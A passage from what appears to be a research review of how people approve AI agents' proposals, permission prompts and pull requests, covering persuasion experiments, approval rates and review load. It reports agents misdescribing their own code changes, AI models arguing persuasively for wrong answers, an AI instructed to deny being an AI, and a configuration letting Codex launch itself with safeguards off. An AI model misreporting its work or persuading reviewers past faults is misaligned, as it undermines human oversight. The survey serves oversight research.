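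The reviewer also needs to see the exact action, taken from the software that will perform it. The first two screens differed only in that the second added exact details, and the rate of harmful approvals was 55.0% with the first and 43.3% with the second. An agent's own description is less reliable. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) applied an automatic score to 23,247 pull requests written by agents, which fully fit the pattern of proposals that only humans can apply. The score marked 406 descriptions (1.7%) as clearly inconsistent with the code. It missed 45% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample, so the true share is probably higher.

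The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22.0%, it understated how much it had changed. Understatement is more dangerous for a reviewer who trusts the description, because the code then contains changes they don't expect. Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests with clearly mismatched descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Some reviewers may have noticed the mismatch, but many of these pull requests may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the pull request contains any changes.

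When the harm depends on earlier steps, as with report.csv, seeing the exact action is not enough, and the reviewer also needs a statement of the steps' combined effect and a way to check each part of it. There is still little evidence that such a statement works better than a full log, and long chains of steps may need more than one sentence.

Finally, the reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. The best test of this involved fact-checking rather than approvals. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Some had help from an AI assistant, and the researchers varied which parts of its work people saw. The researchers focused on 280 hard sentences about which the assistant was unsure.

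When people saw only search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the quotations did no measurable harm. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help where it was wrong. In a later round with people who had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy overall.

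Explanations may be less risky when they stay close to the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking experiment, people followed wrong advice no more often when it came with an explanation that drew on the relevant passages than when it came without one. This doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues, whose comparison group received no advice. In both experiments, however, an AI system chose the passages, and *Show me the evidence* warns that genuine quotations can still mislead if the selection is one-sided. This danger is separate from persuasive wording. In the example of the failing checkout page, the engineer should therefore open the memory graph in the monitoring system and look at several whole evenings, including hours the agent left out of its proposal.

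## Experiments on how persuasive AI-written arguments are

Most proposals include the agent's argument for the change. An engineer will usually read it before checking the memory graph, and may half believe it by then. Researchers have measured how strongly AI-written text persuades readers, but mostly on quiz answers, political opinions and news headlines, and never on a privileged change. Experiments on AI advice that comes with reasons are closest to the propose-then-apply pattern, because participants accept or reject a specific recommendation.

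### Language models against paid human persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people an online quiz and a chat partner who argued for one of the two possible answers to each question. The partner was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human partners earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the partner had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI or unhelpful. Another 180 people took the quiz alone and answered 70.2% of the questions correctly.

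| | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Followed arguments for the right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Followed arguments for the wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Accuracy after arguments for the right answer | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy after arguments for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 55.1% |

(With two possible answers, following an argument for the right one should be the same as answering correctly. The figures differ by six or seven points, perhaps because some questions asked for forecasts.)

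Claude's misleading arguments cut accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as the human persuaders' did. Its truthful arguments also helped more. The odds that people followed Claude were about 1.4 times the odds that they followed a human persuader when the answer was right, and about 1.5 times when it was wrong. Claude's lead in percentage points was much larger for wrong answers (10.3 against 3.5), but right answers left little room for improvement because people already followed the human persuaders to them 85% of the time.

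If each wrong answer stood for a faulty proposal, people would miss 30% of the faulty proposals when nobody argued and 45% when Claude argued for approval. Unlike the quiz takers, a real reviewer can look things up, but has to think to do it.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 cut people's accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8% when it argued for wrong answers. Overall, though, people followed it about as often as they had followed the human persuaders in the first experiment, so whether an AI is more persuasive than people depends on the model. The comparison with no argument at all matters more for a reviewer, and both models made people much less accurate than that baseline when they argued for wrong answers.

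Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank by roughly a point with each question, from about 13 points at the start to about 4 by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner had almost no effect. But half of Claude's arguments were for wrong answers, so the quiz takers had many chances to notice when it was wrong. A reviewer whose agent errs once in a hundred proposals has few such chances, and a long run of sound proposals may build trust instead, as the ten correct suggestions did in the mammogram experiment.

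Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. When Liu and colleagues tested five features of the text together, only the density of words such as "completely" and "totally" helped explain Claude's success. This analysis was exploratory, and DeepSeek persuaded fewer people than Claude even though it used such words more often. Banning overconfident wording might therefore achieve little.

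### More claims, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examined what makes language models persuasive. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had had no persuasive conversation.

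Some participants read a 200-word message instead, which is closer to the explanation in a proposal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with it moved them by about 9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and about 10.5. Over a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. A reviewer who asks an agent to defend its change starts a conversation, which may strengthen the agent's influence unless its answers point to something the reviewer can check.

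The models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be persuasive. Emotional and moral strategies were less effective, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points.

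However, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate when told to use facts. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. That is more than nine inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two.

The false claims don't seem to have made the arguments more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make information up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims. This makes a reviewer's job harder, because a long explanation full of factual claims is more convincing, takes longer to check and probably contains more errors. The researchers estimate that a model set up for maximum persuasion would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly a third of them inaccurate.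 At a minute per claim, checking them all would take almost four times as long as the six-minute careful review in the capacity example.

These experiments concerned political opinions, which people cannot check by running a test, and used models no newer than spring 2025. More capable models may be somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that persuasion increases by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model, but they found larger differences between models of the same size that were trained differently afterward.

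### Training that rewards convincing answers

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made a model's wrong answers more convincing. The *Science* experiments deliberately selected for persuasiveness. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

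Selecting replies only for persuasiveness added 2.3 points to the openly available models' persuasive effect of 7.3, but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. For commercial models, the average gain in persuasiveness was 0.6 points. By contrast, training the open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate, without making the models significantly more persuasive.

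OpenAI's ordinary training produced a larger shift. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The researchers could not see OpenAI's training methods, so the cause is unknown.

Agents that write proposals could face the same pressure. If a developer trained an agent on whether reviewers accepted its proposals, the training would reward better changes, but also better arguments for bad changes. The catch rate could then fall while the approval rate rose, and the developer might mistake the rise for an improvement in the agent. Generating several drafts and submitting the one most likely to be approved would have a similar effect without any training.

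### From opinions to actions

Experiments on opinions might not predict actions well, because someone who agrees a little more with a political statement risks nothing, whereas an engineer who runs a bad command may lose a database. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can also change what people do in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, using 14,779 British adults and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had discussed a neutral topic with an AI.

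The results support the objection that opinion experiments are a poor guide to which texts make people act, but they don't show that people's actions are harder to influence. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on actions, but they had only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and 8 in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

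The effect on opinions was mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and the effect on signing was mainly among those who already had. Reviewers resemble the supporters in that they usually expect to approve a proposal, because most proposals are sound. An agent's text then only has to remove the last reason to look more closely, which is probably easier than overcoming opposition. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were being paid for their attention.

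In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners every day for a week. They believed that both were people, but one was an AI agent instructed to deny being one. The agent delayed its replies, added small typing errors and revived conversations that had gone quiet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app, which is somewhat like asking someone to run a command. When the AI asked, 46% complied, compared with 18% when the human asked, which works out to ten people and four.

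A difference of six people is small, and the requests differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The volunteers also sent the AI 70% to 80% of all their messages, so it had more chances to win them over. They trusted it more, and one described it as "a very good listener". Reviewers know they are dealing with software, which may protect them from this kind of attachment. But a reviewer may work with the same pleasant, attentive agent for months, and no experiment has followed anyone for that long.

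### Reasons attached to advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an experiment from 2020, seeing an AI's reasons mostly made people agree with it more, although people often assume that reasons will help them spot its mistakes. The experiment used three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance exam. An AI recommended an answer and showed how confident it was, and some participants also saw reasons. For the reviews, these were highlighted phrases. For the logic questions, one of the researchers had written a short supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, much as an agent might argue for a bad change.

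Seeing reasons for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and people did not do significantly better overall on any task than they did with the confidence score alone. On the beer reviews, for example, they averaged 88% with reasons and 89% without. On the book reviews, reasons improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and may have learned to rely on it less.

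The AI in this experiment was wrong on 16% of the reviews and 35% of the logic questions. When faults are much rarer than that, an explanation that makes reviewers accept more of everything will raise their overall accuracy while lowering the share of faults they catch. Overall accuracy is therefore as poor a test of explanations as the approval rate is a test of reviewers.

Showing people arguments for the two most likely answers made them agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but it did not significantly improve their final accuracy. People who doubt a recommendation may still not know the right answer, but a reviewer of proposals can reject a doubtful change without knowing what the correct one would be.

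Seeing an AI's reasons helps people reject its wrong suggestions in some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had 731 people look for the exits of mazes while a simulated AI suggested an exit. In the first experiment, one suggestion in five was wrong. Some people saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Wrong routes ran through a wall, so anyone who followed the line would find the error. The highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it reduced how often they did so in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across.

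The researchers explain this by how much effort checking takes. Highlighting the route saves little effort in a small maze, where a person can find the exit about as easily as they can check the route, but it saves a great deal in a large one. When the same route appeared as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which were hard to check, people accepted wrong exits as often as they did with no explanation.

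A saved Terraform plan that lists a database for destruction makes a fault easy to see, as the highlighted route did in the maze experiment. A paragraph about why the database needs more memory is more like the written directions, and is less useful because the reviewer may have nothing to check it against. A mistaken diagnosis can also be consistent throughout, whereas the experiment guaranteed that every wrong route crossed a wall.

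Reading an AI's reasons may also make reviewers rely less on what they already know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports this effect. The raw reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was too long to show participants, so for the fuller version, the researchers had an AI rewrite it as three reasons for the final decision, in the first person and as if the thinking were still going on. Agents' explanations often have a similar form. The effect would be harmful in review, because the reviewer may be the only one who knows that a database named "test" holds live customer records.

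### Explanations for false verdicts

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of an AI's explanations separately from that of its verdicts. Their 589 participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, and the other also saw explanations.

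A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a misleading explanation raised it by another 0.32. Together they raised belief by about a quarter of the scale, and the verdict accounted for more than two-thirds of that increase. Hiding an agent's explanation might therefore leave much of its influence in place, because a proposal is itself a recommendation to make a change.

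Misleading explanations also changed people's ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did. The researchers had not planned this comparison. The difference may arise because an honest verdict often confirms what the reader already thinks, which leaves less to change.

Misleading explanations were less persuasive when their logic was bad. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation didn't support the verdict than when it did, a difference roughly equal to the average increase in belief from a misleading explanation. Self-rated knowledge of the subject didn't protect people. Those who considered themselves better informed believed false headlines slightly more after a misleading explanation.

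The explanations came from GPT-3, according to an earlier version of the work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). That model is several generations old, though the researchers partly made up for its weakness by generating several explanations for each headline and keeping the most relevant. Current models make fewer logical errors, so bad logic would probably do less to help readers spot deception today. The earlier version also covers trivia questions and mislabels at least one, listing as deceptive the true statement that an aircraft's black box is bright orange. The results above concern only the headlines.

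### Would an engineer run the command?

No published experiment seems to have measured how approval rates change when an agent argues differently for the same proposed action. Hossain and colleagues came close by comparing four approval screens, but they varied the facts shown rather than the agent's argument. An experiment to test this would be simple to design. Reviewers would see the same proposals, some of them faulty, with no explanation, a plain one, or one written to persuade. The researchers would compare catch rates and false-alarm rates, since persuasive text could change either.

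Quiz takers and newspaper readers may be poor stand-ins for engineers, who know the system, have tools to test a claim and will be held responsible for any damage. The maze experiments support this objection, because people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer paid more. The prospect of an outage should likewise make engineers check more carefully. The effect of AI text on professionals who review changes to their own systems may well be smaller than the 15 points by which Claude lowered quiz scores.

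But skill and motivation help only if the reviewer has something to check the agent's account against, and often there is little. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), researchers interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about the agents they use. The study found that people often understand an agent mainly through what they can see of it, and that time, fatigue and trust affect how closely they watch. The practitioners also wanted to be able to work out what had happened afterwards, which suggests that they sometimes can't.

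The strength of the objection therefore depends on which part of a proposal the reviewer has to judge. Good writing can't change what a Terraform plan lists, but an engineer who knows the cause of an outage only from the agent's explanation is in much the same position as the quiz takers.

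## Records of how people approve agents' requests in daily use

Records of daily use cover people who, unlike quiz takers, have real systems to protect. The records give approval rates but almost never the share of harmful requests that people caught, because nobody knows which requests were harmful. The most detailed records concern permission prompts, but pull requests written by agents are much closer to the pattern in which an agent proposes a change and a human applies it.

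### Prompts that people nearly always approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported 97%. The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% doesn't necessarily mean that users became less careful, because the models had changed and more users had written rules that stop some prompts from appearing.

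Even a strict check can approve nearly everything it reviews. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI by its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and none to the network. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but an automated check reviewed them instead and approved 713, or 99%. The same check refused about 90% of the overreaching actions that OpenAI had constructed to test it. A 97% approval rate is therefore not enough to show that Claude Code's users approve requests without properly checking them. The experiment in which 1,053 testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands is stronger evidence.

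### Standing rules and disabled prompts

Many users skip some approval prompts by writing rules in advance. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users, which would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of users who wrote rules, which would mean that about half did.

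Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some time switched off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The 25% is more worrying because those sessions started with no human approval of individual actions, whereas a single click on a harmless command is enough to count a user in the 62%. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits among OpenAI's staff. A sizable minority let Codex run every command beginning with "python", and one settings file allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with its safeguards off.

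These habits make the 97% harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that users still see. If people mainly turn off prompts for routine requests, the remaining requests are riskier than average, and approving 97% of them is more troubling. But a rule that allows all Python programs also lets some of the most dangerous requests through without a prompt, so they aren't counted.

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience using them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping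 in.

That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting had little to do with safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) or to stop Claude when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Dangerous actions were not among the five most common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented one. An interruption may also come too late, for example if the agent has already sent an email. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so some of the difference may have existed from the start.

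### Why people reject more plans than actions

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions. Taste may explain part of this gap. Users may also read plans more carefully, because they see a plan before the work begins, when changes are easy to make.

A plan also contains more to object to. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, the chance of objecting to at least one step in a 16-step plan would be

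1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%.

The whole gap between how often users reject plans and how often they reject permission prompts could arise because a plan covers many operations, even if users pay no extra attention to each step. Proposals also cover many operations at once, so reviewers are likely to refuse them more often than permission prompts even if they are no more vigilant. To find out whether people review plans better, researchers would have to plant faults in some plans and compare how often users reject the faulty and the sound ones.

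### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harmful actions in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored 7. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where an automated check reviews the actions. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

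The comparison doesn't show how risky an ordinary session is, because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would be seriously harmful, which would reverse the ranking and make auto mode the riskier of the two.

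Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because more was at stake, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. It would look better than it is if the more careful users kept it. Standing rules may also have let some harmful commands run in manual sessions without a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so part of the gap between the modes may come from commands that users were never asked to approve.

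The grading may also favour auto mode. Auto mode uses a model to check actions, and the model that grades the results may miss the same harmful actions that the check lets through. The result agrees with the experiment with testers but is much weaker evidence. In both modes, the agent could also act without a person applying the change.

### How many pull requests people merge

Most research on agents' pull requests uses the AIDev dataset. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 pull requests by five agents, about 90% of them from Codex. They identified agents by account names, branch names and credit lines, so the dataset misses agents that leave none of these. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) uses 71,677 pull requests selected from a larger release, covering six agents up to October 2025.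 It warns that pooled figures can contradict the pattern within each agent, partly because the data cover different months for different agents.

A person almost always makes the decision to merge. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found an approver that looked like an agent in only 54 merged pull requests (0.24%). In 33 of those, a person had finished a review before a bot completed the merge. However, an agent that merged through its user's account could look like a person in such records.

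The share of agents' pull requests that people merge depends on the agent and on which pull requests researchers count. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives average rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68% for Copilot after excluding, among others, pull requests that were still open and those that had no comments from anyone but their creator.

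All these rates are far below the 97% for permission prompts, but an unmerged pull request doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer caught a fault. The request may be a duplicate, or its author may have lost interest. Edits before the merge are better evidence that a reviewer engaged with the content. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Projects merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged requests needed no further modification. So projects merged about 46% of all the proposals exactly as submitted and about 38% after changes.

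*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers the kind of change in the checkout example, edits to text files that describe servers and other infrastructure. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents whose involvement was undisclosed, compared with 78.9% of pull requests by people. But within the same repository, they merged the agents' pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often. The agents' overall rate was higher because people use them disproportionately in repositories that merge nearly everything. The agents' changes were also longer, with a median of 302 lines compared with 71 for people's changes.

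### Who can press the merge button

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) has data on agents that lack the right to merge. In five repositories, most of the agents' pull requests came from Devin, an agent that works through its own account. Projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of humans'. Somebody other than the author reviewed or commented on about nine in ten of both kinds, but approved only 35% of the agents' and 53% of the humans'. Projects merged about 95% of the approved pull requests of each kind.

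Much of the gap came from pull requests that nobody else had approved. Projects merged 61% of those written by humans, usually because the author merged them, but only 12% of those written by agents. In the repository of Airbyte, a data-transfer tool, other people approved 72 of 169 agent pull requests and only 17 of 162 human ones. Yet the project merged 152 of the human pull requests and only 71 of the agent ones. The agents thus faced a stricter check than the human developers did, because they couldn't merge their own pull requests.

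Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually submit pull requests through the account of the developer who runs them, and that developer may have the right to merge. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged the pull request in 77.5% of merged agent cases, compared with 57.6% of human ones. For these agents, the figure means that the person who asked for the change often merges it alone, not that agents merge their own work.

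### Whether anyone reviews before merging

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 391 Java repositories, reports that the median time to merge a pull request was 0.6 hours with an agent's help and 9.7 hours without. Many of these projects were tiny, with a median of three stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and three contributors. Nobody could have spent longer than the time to merge reading the finished pull request before it was merged, but a developer who watched the agent write the code may have reviewed it before submitting it.

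Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. Only AI tools had reviewed another 23%, and people had taken part in reviewing 15.9%. But in repositories where the researchers could compare agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of all agent ones and 31% of all human ones, so sparse human review is not peculiar to agents' work. About a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 1.6% of their comments on human ones.

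A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) used the same family of data and found that 88.7% of agent pull requests had one person overseeing them. Their figure is higher than 15.9% probably because they also used records of who committed code and who merged or closed the pull request.

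*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record, using the full history of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, close to the steady share of about 14% for human pull requests. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. Projects also seem to have chosen which changes to review. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

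Whether review has become less independent depends on how one counts the person who runs the agent. The table shows averages per project over the whole period, so the early months, when review was rarest, raise the values in the top row.

| Who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person running the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
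| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the author reviewed 65.5% of agent pull requests, compared with 48.0% of human ones, if the agent counts as the author. The figure for agents drops to 25.4% if the person running the agent counts as the author instead. The higher figure is the fairer test of the propose-then-apply pattern, which requires only a person between the agent and the change. The lower one is more relevant to an organisation that wants the work checked by someone who didn't set the task.

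More recent evidence is limited. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) looked at 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer other than the author. The sample is small, and the share that did have one ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of agents. The finding justifies a larger study but is weak evidence on its own.

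AI reviewers don't seem to be a full substitute for human ones. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) analysed 3,109 pull requests that had received review comments. Projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI tools, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. They attribute the gap to unhelpful AI comments, but people may also choose to review the pull requests they already want to merge.

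### Whether reviewers relax with experience

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews were comments without a verdict. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over roughly the same months, approvals of human pull requests in the same repositories fell, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient towards everyone.

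Yu and colleagues think approval fatigue best explains the rise in approvals, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find nothing wrong approve without commenting, and the study didn't measure code quality. Approval rose with a reviewer's experience but barely over calendar time, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But reviewers who also set the agent's tasks may have learned to give it better instructions. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports almost the same rise, 14.9 percentage points, but the two studies probably share data because their figures are so similar.

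The findings of Yu and colleagues and of Agarwal and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a project can review more of its agents' pull requests while each reviewer looks less closely. The trend may also depend on how many pull requests an account submits. In open-source repositories for AI research, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that for "fleet operators", accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, the share formally reviewed by someone other than the author fell below 30%. Among repositories that were active throughout, the share fell only to about 40%, so part of the decline came from changes in which repositories were in the data.

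### AI-drafted replies in clinics

Clinicians are far more selective about AI drafts than Claude Code's users are about permission prompts. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, the average clinician used 20% of the available drafts. The share varied widely by job. In primary care, pharmacists used 44% and the group that included doctors used 15%.

People who use an AI's draft may still edit it before sending it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting for 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227, so at most a quarter of all replies can have gone out unedited. In one example, the AI advised a patient with norovirus to wait until three weeks after the symptoms before sending a stool sample. The clinician changed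 this to four weeks after the virus and explained what would happen if the result was high.

In Biro and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, between 35% and 45% of doctors sent each flawed draft unedited. Those doctors had invented patients, whereas clinicians at work may know the patient and already have a reply in mind. But low use of drafts doesn't show how often clinicians catch errors, since they may discard a draft for its tone or length, just as high approval of prompts doesn't show how often people miss them. Refusing is also easier for clinicians than for developers. A clinician who ignores a draft just writes a reply, as before, while a developer who refuses a prompt may halt the agent's work.

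## Measurements of review load and reviewers' skill

When agents write proposals faster than people can read them, either the proposals wait or reviewers spend less time on each one. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. At six minutes each, as in the capacity example, reading them all would take 1.7 million hours a month, the full-time work of more than 10,000 people. Many of these pull requests probably go to tiny projects with nobody waiting to review them, so the total is a poor guide to a typical reviewer's workload, and records from inside companies are more useful.

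### Review load at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from a mid-sized software company, covering January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. This is close to the propose-then-apply pattern, although late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically, and those fall outside it.

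The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Very roughly, each reviewer faced 3.5 times as many lines as before.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The numbers below combine these shares with the growth in volume, scaled so that the company starts with 100 pull requests.

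| | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review grew ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The capacity formula predicts this pattern if people have a fixed amount of time for careful reading. Some of the approvals without comment may also have followed careful reading.

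Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against gradual damage. Both measures count only faults that somebody noticed. The number of reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, and their share fell only because other pull requests increased faster.

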